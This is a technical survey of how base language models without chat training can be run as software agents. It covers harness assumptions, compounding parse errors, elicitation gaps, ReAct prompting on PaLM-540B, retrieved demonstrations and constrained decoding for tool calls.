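# Running base language models as agents without chat training

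## What agent software expects and a base model lacks

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict how a text continues, using a very large body of web pages, books, computer code and other text. Developers turn base models into chat assistants such as ChatGPT through further training, called *post-training*, which includes supervised fine-tuning on example inputs and desired outputs, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning. Post-training also turns a model into an *agent*, which works on a task by issuing commands to a computer, reading the results and issuing further commands.

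Some researchers try to run base models as agents without post-training, mainly because of cost. A laboratory has to pick a checkpoint (a saved state of the model's weights) before paying for the post-training that would reveal how good an agent it makes. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) connected six base checkpoints to ordinary agent software and counted the tasks each solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for which a patch must pass the repository's own tests. Five of the six solved nothing, although their post-trained releases score between 38.8% and 80.6%. The sixth, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B-Base, solved 20.2%, which Yu and colleagues attribute more to familiarity with agent-style text than to coding ability.

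A zero here may mean that the five checkpoints cannot repair software, or that they can but the agent software never received a usable command. *APTBench* (2025), a set of static tests for base models, called it "not feasible" to run such models on real multi-turn agent tasks from start to finish. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author, Jiarui Qin, presented a method for doing so. With this method, six base models solved a measurable share of such tasks with no change to their weights.

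### Next-token prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, which training adjusts to make the text in the training corpus more probable. To generate text, a program picks a token from the model's distribution over the next token, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks something other than the most likely token. Generation ends when the program picks a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

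This procedure doesn't mark any part of the text as a request, so an answer is only one of the things that might follow a request. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that asks for a tiramisu recipe. A model without tuning may continue with a request for a cake recipe, because some texts are lists of requests. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows the same behavior in Ministral 3 3B, a recent small model whose base version extends an instruction that the tuned version answers.

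### One turn of the agent loop

An *agent harness* is the program that connects a model to a computer. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness for OpenAI's coding agent as a loop in which the model produces either tool calls or replies to the user. Most harnesses work this way.

Suppose the task is to fix a function that crashes on 29 February. The harness assembles the *context*, which is the full text that the model will continue. It contains standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of the available tools, the bug report, and whatever has happened in the run so far. The model then generates some *reasoning*, for instance that it should look at the file that handles dates, followed by a *tool call*, which is a command in a fixed format that the harness can parse. The harness *executes* the command in an isolated copy of the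 repository and appends the output to the context as an *observation*. The loop repeats with the longer context until the model submits its work or uses up its steps. The full record of the run is its *trajectory*.

In this loop, the model only continues a text. The text keeps growing because every observation stays in the context. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once.

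### What the harness takes for granted

Developers write harnesses for post-trained models, and the code relies on habits that post-training instills. A harness assumes that

- the model obeys the system prompt;
- the model treats chat markers as boundaries between speakers;
- tool calls follow the prescribed schema;
- the model stops at the end of its own turn;
- the model submits when the work is done, and not before.

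An invented run shows how all of this can go wrong at once. The harness instructs the model to send one command per step as a JSON object (a notation of keys and values in braces), and to send "submit" once the fix works. It adds the bug report about 29 February and closes with the marker that opens the model's turn. A base model might continue:

> These rules apply to all contributors. The first step is to open the file with `cat dates.py`. The file contains `parse_date()`, which splits the text on hyphens. After the fix, all 12 tests passed. Issue 13 is that `format_date()` prints the wrong month.

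This text is quite a good continuation of a page about software issues, but the harness can't use any of it. The opening sentence adds to the rules instead of following them. The turn marker had no effect. The only command is in ordinary prose, where the parser will not find it. The text then gives the contents of a file nobody has opened and the result of tests nobody has run, and moves on to a different bug without submitting anything for this one.

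Invented tool output is a common failure in practice. Yu and colleagues gave one checkpoint a plain-text transcript that ended with a label for a tool call. The checkpoint continued in prose in 47.9% of generations, and 56% of those, or about 27% of all generations, contained a made-up tool result or user message. A fabrication that stays in the context does more harm than a formatting error because the model then continues from made-up evidence. A harness can limit the damage by cutting off the output after the first complete command.

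Chat markers fail in base models because their function is a convention that models learn in post-training. Hewitt and colleagues found that their base model tended to copy the markers' angle brackets as if they were ordinary text. Post-trained models also depend on the convention. OpenAI warns in its documentation that its open-weight gpt-oss models "will not work correctly" outside the format they learned, and according to OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, a wrongly formatted prompt at minimum makes tool calling worse. So a base model's trouble with a particular schema is weak evidence about its general ability. Worked examples in the prompt, or decoding that permits only well-formed calls, can supply the schema without training.

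A base model may keep working without submitting until it hits the step limit, as in the invented case. Qin and colleagues also found that some base models declared the task finished before changing any files, a problem they call submit bias.

### How small error rates compound

Call the share of a model's outputs that the harness can read as valid actions its *parse rate*, $q$. If a run takes $n$ steps and each step parses independently with probability $q$, then

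$$P(\text{no malformed step})=q^{\,n}.$$

Qin and colleagues tested successive checkpoints of one 30-billion-parameter model, and their results give two realistic values of $q$. The model's tool calls were valid 79.78% of the time at the end of its first pretraining stage and 97.06% at the end of the second. Both figures include some help, since each run began with three steps copied from another model's trajectory. Over 20 steps, the chance of a run with no invalid calls is about 1% at the first rate ($0.80^{20}$) and about 54% at the second ($0.97^{20}$).

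Retries change this a great deal. If the harness discards a malformed output and samples again, up to $r$ times, the chance that a step eventually parses rises to $1-(1-q)^{r+1}$, which replaces $q$ in the formula.

| Parse rate per output | Clean 20-step runs, no retry | One retry per step | Two retries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 44% | 85% |
| 0.97 | 54% | 98% | 99.9% |

The independence assumption is weak. The model continues from whatever is in its context, so a malformed output left there makes another more likely. At temperature zero, retrying with an unchanged prompt reproduces the same failure, so the table's retry columns don't apply. Failures can also be concentrated in a few runs. If one run in five is malformed throughout and the other four are clean, the average parse rate is 80% and 80% of runs are clean, rather than the 1% expected under independence. The average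 parse rate alone therefore doesn't determine the share of usable runs.

A malformed step doesn't have to end a run. A harness can return an error message and let the model continue, so that only that step is lost. Under the 30-step limit that Qin and colleagues set, a model with $q=0.80$ would lose about six steps to formatting errors.

### How little chat training changes in a single answer

The optimistic view of base models goes back to chat experiments on models that are now several generations old. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared a tuned model, Llama-2-7B-chat, with its base version, token by token. The tuned model answered 1,000 instructions, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same preceding text and recorded how highly it ranked the tuned model's token. That token was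 the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The tokens that the base model ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as greetings, connecting words and safety disclaimers.

If tuning changes so little, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, made up of a system prompt and three example answers in the style of a polished assistant. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the results from 1 to 5. Llama-2-7B scored 2.90 with a bare template and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the official chat version's 4.47. The Mistral-7B base model scored 4.63 with URIAL, higher than the official tuned version's 4.44. All the open models in the comparison remained weak at coding and mathematics, and Lin and colleagues acknowledged that coding might still need tuning.

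Hewitt and colleagues tested how crude an intervention could be and still produce instruction following. In one experiment they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,030 answers with the instructions removed. This model won 43.3% of comparisons against a model trained on the complete instruction-answer pairs, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untouched base model won 2.4%. The base model's weights must therefore already have linked instructions to suitable answers. A direct test supported this. The base model gave an instruction's true answer a higher probability than a random other answer 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned model.

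Their second intervention needs no training at all. It multiplies the base model's next-token distribution by a distribution that the researchers wrote by hand:

$$p_a(w\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\;p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $w$ is a candidate token, $x$ is the text so far, and $Z(x)$ rescales the products so that they sum to one. The three rules in $p_{\text{rules}}$ make the end-of-text token steadily more likely as the answer grows, make 15 particular tokens more or less likely by fixed amounts, and penalize every token already in the answer. With this adapter, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons. Removing the end-of-text rule lowered this to 10.4%, the largest drop from removing any one rule, so a good part of what the base model lacked was the ability to end its answers at the right point.

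These results deserve some caution. A 24.4% win rate is still a clear loss, and Hewitt and colleagues could not rule out that Llama-2's pretraining data contained instruction examples. However, training on answers alone worked about as well for OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included any.

Later studies found weaker results for prompting. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, ran URIAL on nine base models and compared each with its official tuned version on MT-Bench, a two-turn chat test with scores up to 10. The tuned version had the higher average across both turns in all nine comparisons. They also found that the examples helped less than it had seemed. With URIAL's temperature of zero and its penalty on repeated tokens, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 without examples, against 7.00 with URIAL.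 More examples do not reliably close the gap either. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) gave the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B identical prompts for sorting bank customers' queries. The base version was near chance with one to five examples per category and remained well behind the tuned version with 50 and 70.

The most relevant numbers for agents are the second-turn scores in the MT-Bench comparison. GPT-4's base model with URIAL fell from 7.96 on the first turn to 5.04 on the second, while the tuned GPT-4 went from 8.96 to 9.03. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the drop came from a lack of multi-turn examples in the prompt. Adding some raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73. If a base model's score drops this much on one follow-up question, its performance could drop far more over twenty rounds of commands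 and outputs, though no chat test measures that.

The studies' methods also give reason to expect trouble with agents. Lin and colleagues always showed the base model the tuned model's text up to the position in question, so their 77.7% figure doesn't cover a base model continuing from its own text, where earlier departures from the tuned model's choices remain in the context. The differences were largest in the opening tokens of an answer, and an agent run has a new opening at every step. One of Hewitt and colleagues' rules, a penalty on repeated tokens, suits chat prose but could hurt a coding agent, which has to repeat file names and variable names exactly. A shell also rejects a command with one wrong character, whereas a judge can give an awkward answer partial credit.

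### Reading a low score

Single attempts understate what a model can do, so many of these evaluations report *pass@k*, the share of tasks that at least one of $k$ independent attempts solves. Researchers usually run $n\ge k$ attempts per task, count the $c$ successes, and average the following estimate over all tasks, a method that Qin and colleagues credit to Chen and colleagues (2021):

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

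With two successes in eight attempts, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is about 79%. The measure is useful for finding hidden ability because it counts tasks that a model solves only occasionally, but formatting errors can still lower the score. If a model could solve every task but completed only 1.2% of its runs without a malformed step, and any malformed step made the run fail, its pass@8 would be about 9%.

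The quantity of real interest is the *elicitation gap*. Let $B$ be a base checkpoint's score and $T$ the score of the same weights after tuning. The difference splits into two parts,

$$T-B=E+A,$$

where $E$, the elicitation gap, reflects ability that was already in the weights, and $A$ is ability that tuning added. Experiments measure only the sum. Better ways of running the base model raise $B$ and so reveal a portion of $E$, but when they stop helping, the remainder could be either $A$ or a portion of $E$ that nobody has found a way to reach. How to read the remainder depends on why the base model failed.

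Unreadable format is the most superficial reason for failure, and sometimes a harness setting causes it. When Yu and colleagues capped each output at 512 tokens, 95% of generations hit the cap and broke off mid-command. Doubling the cap raised the parse rate from 68% to 80% without changing the weights.

Poor persistence means that the model writes valid commands but does not carry the work through. It repeats a command that has already failed, or keeps exploring and never edits. In Qin and colleagues' data, for example, 34.67% of runs by the base version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 ended with an empty patch, compared with 1.60% for the post-trained version. The two versions ran under different prompts and formats, so not all of that difference is due to tuning. In a smaller sample of 100 tasks with three runs each, 63.3% of the base model's non-empty patches passed the tests. This suggests that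 the model has the skill to solve some of the tasks it fails to finish, though the tasks where it produced a patch were probably the easier ones.

When a model issues valid commands and finishes the work but its patch is wrong, the remaining explanation is missing skill. The 30-billion-parameter model with 97.06% valid tool calls produced a patch that could be applied in 36.33% of its 4,000 runs and solved the task in 10.15%. Nearly three quarters of its applicable patches therefore failed the tests, and fixing the format would not have made them pass.

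## ReAct on PaLM-540B: tool use from examples in the prompt

Chat tests stop after one or two answers, but an agent run can take dozens of steps. *ReAct*, by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), is the classic evidence that a base model can get through such a run. They put one to six worked examples in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a Google base model with 540 billion parameters, without changing its weights. The model then searched Wikipedia to answer questions and check claims, carried out chores in a text game and bought products on a simulated shopping site.

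Google trained PaLM before the ReAct format existed, so the model must have learned the format from the prompt. This makes PaLM a cleaner test case than current base models, many of which were probably trained on large numbers of agent transcripts.

### The prompt

ReAct writes an agent run as plain text with three kinds of line: *thoughts*, which hold the model's reasoning, *actions*, which hold its commands, and observations. Formally, Yao and colleagues enlarge the set of actions available to the agent:

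$$\hat{A}=A\cup L$$

Here $A$ is the set of commands the environment accepts and $L$ is the set of all possible text. A thought is an action from $L$. It changes only the context and returns no observation, but later steps can use it.

For HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two or more Wikipedia passages, the researchers wrote six complete runs by hand and placed them before the new question. The first run asks for the elevation of the area that extends under the eastern part of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building). A shortened version follows.

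| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the area, then its elevation | `Search[Colorado orogeny]` | The article's opening, which omits the eastern sector |
| 2 | Look for the eastern sector in the article | `Lookup[eastern sector]` | It reaches the High Plains |
| 3 | Find the elevation of the High Plains | `Search[High Plains]` | The name could mean either of two regions |
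| 4 | Search for the American region | `Search[High Plains (United States)]` | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| 5 | This answers the question | `Finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]` | |

The demonstration includes a search that goes wrong and the step that corrects it. Another of the six demonstrations shows what to do when Wikipedia has no article under the exact name.

The model can use only three commands. `Search` returns the first five sentences of an article, or five similar titles if no article matches. `Lookup` returns the next sentence that contains a given string, and `Finish` submits the answer. Each command is a word followed by an argument in square brackets, which is much easier for the model to copy from examples than a JSON object with a schema.

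The other tasks used fewer demonstrations. FEVER, in which the model uses Wikipedia to label a claim as supported, refuted or undecidable, had three. ALFWorld, the household text game, had two for each of its six types of chore, and WebShop, the shopping site, had one. Adding more examples did not raise the score on either of the two Wikipedia tasks.

The model writes a thought before every action in HotpotQA and FEVER, but in ALFWorld it decides when to write one. Yao and colleagues mark the ALFWorld thoughts with "think:" after the same angle bracket that precedes a game command, so a run looks much like a transcript of an old text adventure. Such transcripts are common on the web, which may have helped the base model continue the ALFWorld runs.

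### The stop rule

Every demonstration contains observations, so the prompt also teaches the model to write them. Left alone, a base model would issue a search and then invent the result. The usual remedy is a *stop string*, a piece of text that ends generation as soon as the model produces it. LangChain, an open-source library for building agents, includes a version of ReAct whose stop string is a line break followed by "Observation:". The working copy of ReAct in *ReAct 论文注解*, an annotated guide in Chinese, also numbers the string to match the current step. With that numbering, a step works like this:

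1. The program ends the prompt with "Thought 1:", so the model has to begin by reasoning.
2. The model writes a thought and an action, then starts a new line for the observation.
3. The stop string ends generation. The program extracts the command and its argument and runs it.
4. The program adds the real output as the first observation, writes "Thought 2:" and calls the model again.

The stop rule removes much of the danger from the invented tool output that Yu and colleagues observed, but only if the model labels that output correctly. A made-up search result inside a thought would remain in the context. In the HotpotQA prompt, a new question follows each finished run, so a base model may answer and then write a question of its own. The program therefore has to discard everything after the first `Finish`.

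### Results on four tasks

Yao and colleagues built most of their baselines by deleting parts of the same demonstrations. Direct answering keeps only the question and answer, chain of thought removes the actions, and Act removes the thoughts. Another baseline samples 21 chains of thought and takes the majority answer.

| Method | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) | ALFWorld, success (%) | WebShop, success (%) |
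|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 | | |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 | | |
| Majority of 21 chains | 33.4 | 60.4 | | |
| Act | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| ReAct with majority vote, better variant | 35.1 | 64.6 | | |
| Systems trained on the task | 67.5 | 89.5 | 37 | 29.1 |

On HotpotQA, PaLM did slightly better answering from memory than using Wikipedia searches alone, but the differences are small. ReAct scored 29.4% on a random subset of 500 questions, and a sample of that size has a standard error of about two points. Combining ReAct with a majority vote over sampled chains gives better evidence that the searches were useful. One variant starts with ReAct and falls back on the vote if ReAct fails to answer within its step limit. The other starts with the vote and switches to ReAct if fewer than half the chains agree. Both variants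 beat the majority vote alone on both datasets.

Runs on the Wikipedia tasks were also short, limited to seven steps for HotpotQA and five for FEVER, so they provide little evidence about long agent runs. ALFWorld is a harder test because a game can have more than 50 locations and even an expert may need more than 50 steps. ReAct's best prompt succeeded in 71% of 134 games, compared with 37% for the best of eight trials of BUTLER, an agent trained on about 100,000 expert runs for each type of chore.

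The 71% figure comes from the best of six prompts. The average was 57% and the worst was 48%. The prompts differed only in which two of three handwritten demonstrations they contained, and in what order. A range of 23 points is large for such a minor change, and anyone who tests a base checkpoint with a single prompt can't know where in the range the result falls. Yao and colleagues still describe ReAct as robust to the choice of prompt, because even its worst result beat every Act and BUTLER trial. But BUTLER was a fairly weak baseline. Yao and colleagues note that an earlier project got much better results by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small model, on 3,553 ALFWorld tasks. They left it out of the comparison because it trained on all six types of chore together.

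The WebShop test used 500 shopping instructions, such as finding a nightstand with a nickel finish under a given price. With one demonstration, PaLM bought a product that met every requirement 40.0% of the time. An agent trained on 1,012 human runs succeeded 29.1% of the time, and expert humans 59.6%.

Yao and colleagues also ran ReAct on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. It beat PaLM on HotpotQA and ALFWorld, and they suggested that the tuning might be the reason. In the results in their code repository, *ReAct Prompting*, PaLM was ahead on the other two tasks, with 62.2% against 54% on FEVER and 40% against 35.8% on WebShop. These results show that an untuned model could compete with a tuned one on short tasks with simple commands. They don't show that instruction tuning was unimportant, because the models differ in much more than tuning.

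### How much the thoughts contributed

In ALFWorld, removing the thoughts lowered the best score from 71% to 45%. Without them, PaLM lost track of what it had already done or failed to split a chore into parts. When Yao and colleagues replaced the thoughts with repeated statements of the current goal, the average score fell from 57% to 48%, so the content of the thoughts seems to have mattered, not just their presence.

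*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this explanation. It attributes performance in tasks such as ALFWorld to how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the test task, and reports that trivial changes to those examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, can make the method perform worse.

Every ALFWorld prompt contained demonstrations of the same type of chore as the test game. For a game about cleaning lettuce, the prompt showed the agent how to find an object, take it to the sink, clean it and put it in its place. Yao and colleagues kept the type of chore the same when they varied the thoughts, so their comparison is evidence that the thoughts helped. It can't show how much lower the 57% success rate would be, if at all, with demonstrations of a different chore.

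### Where the runs failed

Yao and colleagues sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA answers from each of two methods, ReAct and chain of thought, and labeled all 200 by hand. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of the ReAct failures. Reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chain of thought.

This category includes a pattern specific to ReAct, in which the model repeats its previous thoughts and actions and can't get out of the loop. The researchers suspected that the cause was greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The format may add to the problem, since each repeated step stays in the context and, like a malformed output, probably makes another more likely.

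In another 23% of ReAct's failures, a search returned nothing useful and the model didn't recover, although the prompt included examples of recovery. The remaining 29% were correct answers whose wording didn't match the reference. If the sample is representative, a grader that accepted such answers would raise ReAct's HotpotQA score from 27% to about 48%, with a similar gain for chain of thought.

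In one ALFWorld game, a false statement in one of PaLM's thoughts led it to fail. When a person deleted that statement and added hints to a later thought, the model completed the chore. Because of the hints, the success doesn't count as PaLM's own, but the model evidently could carry out the remaining commands once its context was correct.

### Fine-tuning on 3,000 runs

To see what training would add, Yao and colleagues had the prompted PaLM-540B generate ReAct runs for HotpotQA and collected 3,000 with correct answers. They then fine-tuned the smaller PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B to write such runs from the question alone. They did the same for direct answering, chain of thought and Act.

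ReAct was the worst of the four methods at 8B and 62B when prompted, but the best after fine-tuning. The 8B model fine-tuned with ReAct beat every prompted 62B method, and the fine-tuned 62B model beat every prompted 540B method. Yao and colleagues concluded that smaller models struggle to learn both reasoning and acting from examples in a prompt. A poor prompted ReAct score from a small base model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the underlying skill.

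The comparison between 62B and 540B doesn't measure an elicitation gap, which concerns one set of weights before and after tuning. Let $B_s$ be the prompted score of the model with $s$ billion parameters, and $T_s$ its fine-tuned score. Then

$$T_{62}-B_{540}=(T_{62}-B_{62})-(B_{540}-B_{62}).$$

The left side combines the gain from tuning with the loss from using a smaller model. If the larger model does better under prompting, the difference understates how much tuning improved the 62B model. It also can't be used to estimate the effect of tuning on PaLM-540B, because Yao and colleagues did not fine-tune that model.

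The experiment compares prompting with fine-tuning at the same model size for two models on one dataset. But the prompted models had demonstrations in context and the fine-tuned ones did not, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) controls for this better by giving the model the same kind of few-shot runs in its prompt with and without fine-tuning.

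It is also unclear how much of the gain came from abilities the models already had. The training set was small, at 3,000 examples, and fine-tuning on direct answers or chains of thought worked much worse, which suggests that the models mainly learned how to search rather than new facts. However, the example runs came from a model almost nine times the size of the larger student and used the same dataset as the test. Training lasted 4,000 steps with 64 examples per step, or about 85 passes through the data if each run was one example. The students could well have learned search strategies they didn't have before.

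Later work on tuned models has the same ambiguity. In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three sizes of Llama 2 on ordinary chat data and 1,866 agent runs, generated mostly by GPT-4. Formatting errors, duplicated output and refusals became much rarer, and the researchers inferred that the models had already been capable of agent tasks. But they started from Llama 2's chat versions, because these follow instructions better than the base versions. Chat training itself instills refusals, so some of the failures that AgentTuning reduced would be less common in a base model.

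### Whole runs or snippets

Yao and colleagues warned that complex tasks with many possible actions might need more demonstrations than a model's context could hold. Context windows have grown since 2022, but agent runs have grown longer too. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025), Gupta, Singh and colleagues compared several ways to use that space. They used GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both already tuned as assistants, so their results only suggest what might help a base model.

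They tested on AppWorld, in which an agent writes Python code to operate nine simulated apps, including email, shopping and payments. To collect demonstrations, they had GPT-4o attempt the training tasks, kept each run that passed an automatic check, and used those runs as demonstrations for further attempts. This produced verified runs for 141 tasks.

A whole run goes before the new task and stays in the prompt at every step. If the prompt has $k$ demonstrations of $L$ tokens each and the agent takes $n$ steps, the model processes

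$$n\times k\times L$$

tokens of demonstration text per task. Gupta and colleagues found that each additional demonstration added on the order of 100,000 tokens. Over about 12 steps, that implies a demonstration of roughly 8,000 tokens. A server that saves its computation for the unchanged start of a prompt can avoid much of the expense, but the demonstrations still take up context that the run itself may need.

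To add snippets, the program takes the agent's latest thought after each step, finds up to two similar thoughts in the pool and shows the steps they came from, each with the step that followed. It puts these snippets at the end of the prompt and removes them after the next action. Snippets generally improved results, though by less than whole runs did, and added almost no computation. With two well-chosen runs already in the prompt, adding snippets left GPT-4o's score at 65.8% on the standard test and lowered it from 38.7% to 38.2% on a harder one.

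Snippets may suit base models less well, because while a tuned model can use an inserted snippet as advice, a base model might treat it as the latest part of the current run and continue from the wrong observation. Putting whole runs at the start of the prompt avoids this because the current task comes last.

*CB-Agent* (2026) divides runs even further, into single decisions, each with the context before an action, the available actions and the expert's choice. The component that scores candidate actions then needs no demonstrations in its own prompt, although the agent still uses whole runs to guide its reasoning. This suits a text game with a limited set of moves better than a command line, where the possible commands are practically endless.

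### Fixed or retrieved demonstrations

The program can use the same demonstration for every task or retrieve one that resembles the current task. Gupta and colleagues tested both with GPT-4o on 168 AppWorld tasks.

| Whole runs in the prompt | Tasks solved | Tasks solved in repeated runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 22.0% | 21.9 |
| One fixed, written by hand | 50.6% | 40.5% | 14.6 |
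| One random, from the pool | 58.9% | 43.5% | 14.8 |
| One retrieved by similarity | 64.0% | 57.1% | 13.4 |
| Two retrieved as a set | 65.8% | 61.3% | 11.5 |

Even a random run from the pool beat the handwritten one by about eight points. A real transcript shows the agent's commands and the environment's replies, whereas the handwritten version was simplified. Retrieval most clearly improved reliability, raising the share of tasks solved repeatedly from 43.5% to 57.1%. The second run, chosen so that the pair covered more of what the task required, added under two points, which is too little to mean much with 168 tasks. It also raised the cost per task by about 40%, even though the agent needed fewer steps.

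GPT-4o's runs also helped GPT-4o-mini, which scored 14.3 points higher with two retrieved runs plus snippets than with the fixed demonstration. A base checkpoint that can't yet produce successful runs could use a stronger model's runs as demonstrations.

Gupta and colleagues also compared prompted GPT-4o with agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen-2.5-32B. GPT-4o scored 65.8%, higher than all of these agents except the best, which scored 71.3%. The comparison shows that prompting can be a practical alternative to training. But because the prompted and trained models were different, as with PaLM, it doesn't show how much training would have improved GPT-4o.

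Retrieval makes a score harder to interpret, because a very similar demonstration can supply part of the solution. On 417 harder AppWorld tasks, which involve apps absent from the demonstration pool, replacing the fixed demonstration with two retrieved runs raised GPT-4o's score from 33.6% to 38.7%, a gain of about 5 points compared with 15 on the standard test. Some of the benefit may still come from ability the model already has. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports improvements on abstract puzzles, web tasks and the board game Othello, and links them to better use of what the model has already inferred about its environment from the context. For a base model, a fixed set of demonstrations from unrelated tasks gives the more conservative estimate of ability. Qin and colleagues' reference prefixes are at the other extreme, since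 they come from another model's run on the task being tested.

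## Constrained decoding: allowing only well-formed tool calls

Demonstrations make a well-formed command likely, but a base model can still depart from the format at any token. *Constrained decoding* prevents this by blocking, at each step, every token that could not lead to a valid tool call. It doesn't change the weights and only needs access to the model's next-token probabilities, which a laboratory always has for its own checkpoints.

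### From a schema to a list of allowed tokens

Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, described a fast way to do this and released it in Outlines, an open-source library. They represent the required format as a *finite-state machine*. The machine has a start state, a rule that gives the next state for each character it reads, and one or more accepting states, in which the text is complete. Generation then works as follows:

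1. The program compiles the format, for instance a JSON schema, into a finite-state machine.
2. For each state, it goes through the model's vocabulary and lists the tokens that the machine can read from there.
3. The model computes its next-token probabilities as usual.
4. The program looks up the list for the current state, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one.
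5. It samples a token, moves the machine to the state that this token leads to, and goes back to step 3. It allows the end-of-text token only in an accepting state.

*Mask* is the usual word for the pattern of allowed and blocked tokens. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) gives an exact definition of the allowed set. Let $\delta^*(s,a)$ be the state that the machine reaches from state $s$ after reading every character of token $a$. A state is *live* if some accepting state is still reachable from it. With $\mathcal V$ for the vocabulary, the allowed tokens are

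$$V(s)=\{a\in\mathcal V:\ \delta^*(s,a)\ \text{is live}\},$$

and the program samples from

$$\tilde p(a\mid x,s)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p_\theta(a\mid x)}{\sum_{b\in V(s)}p_\theta(b\mid x)} & \text{if } a\in V(s),\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the text so far.

Willard and Louf mainly contributed step 2. With the precomputed lists, the lookup takes constant time on average, so a program doesn't have to check the whole vocabulary (50,257 candidates for GPT-2) at every token.

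The demonstrations used GPT-2 medium, an early base model with 355 million parameters. Asked what year Noam Chomsky was born, the model produced a rambling answer about a birth near Paris in about 1895. When the mask allowed only a four-digit year beginning with 19, it answered 1952, which was also wrong, since Chomsky was born in 1928.

### TOOLDEC: a mask built from tool documentation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to tool calls in *Syntax Error-Free and Generalizable Tool Use for LLMs via Finite-State Decoding*. Their system, TOOLDEC, builds a finite-state machine from each tool's name and argument types. The model can write anything in text mode until a special token switches the machine to tool mode. The model can then write only the name of an existing tool, followed by arguments of the right type.

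Many tool names span several tokens, so TOOLDEC stores them in a *trie*, a tree in which each branch is a token and each path from the root spells a name. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the tools are `add`, `exp`, `square` and `sqrt`, and the task is to find the area of a square with side 5. The model writes "Its area is" and opens a call.

| Call so far | Tokens allowed next | Token sampled |
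|---|---|---|
| (empty) | `add`, `exp`, `sq` | `sq` |
| `sq` | `uare`, `rt` | `uare` |
| `square` | `(` | `(` |
| `square(` | a sign, or a digit from 1 to 9 | `5` |
| `square(5` | any digit, or `)` | `)` |

After the closing bracket, the machine returns to text mode.

Suppose that in the first row the model gives `sq` a probability of 0.06, `add` 0.03 and `exp` 0.01, with the other 0.90 on tokens that the mask blocks. Rescaling turns these into 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The finished call looks normal, although without the mask the model would have had a 90% chance of writing something else at this step. Tests of a base checkpoint should record the total probability of the blocked tokens at each step, because it shows how unfamiliar the format is to the model.

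Zhang and colleagues first tested TOOLDEC on ToolLLM, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, using two difficult sets of tasks that involve calling public web services. Tasks in the two sets need 6.76 and 8.24 tools on average. The mask enforced ReAct's layout as well as the tool names and arguments. They also tried *fuzzy matching*, which leaves generation unconstrained and then replaces any nonexistent tool name with a similar real one.

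| Result | Task set | Ordinary decoding | Fuzzy matching | TOOLDEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a tool error | I2-Category | 39% | 19% | 0% |
| | I3-Instruction | 47% | 23% | 0% |
| Tasks that reached an answer | I2-Category | 32% | 38% | 42% |
| | I3-Instruction | 18% | 23% | 34% |
| Wins against ChatGPT's answer | I2-Category | 44% | 48% | 55% |
| | I3-Instruction | 44% | 49% | 60% |

The mask eliminated tool errors, and the share of tasks that reached an answer rose by 10 and 16 points, but 58% and 66% of tasks still ended without one. Reaching an answer is a weak measure of success, since it only requires the model to finish within five reasoning steps. A language model judged the wins.

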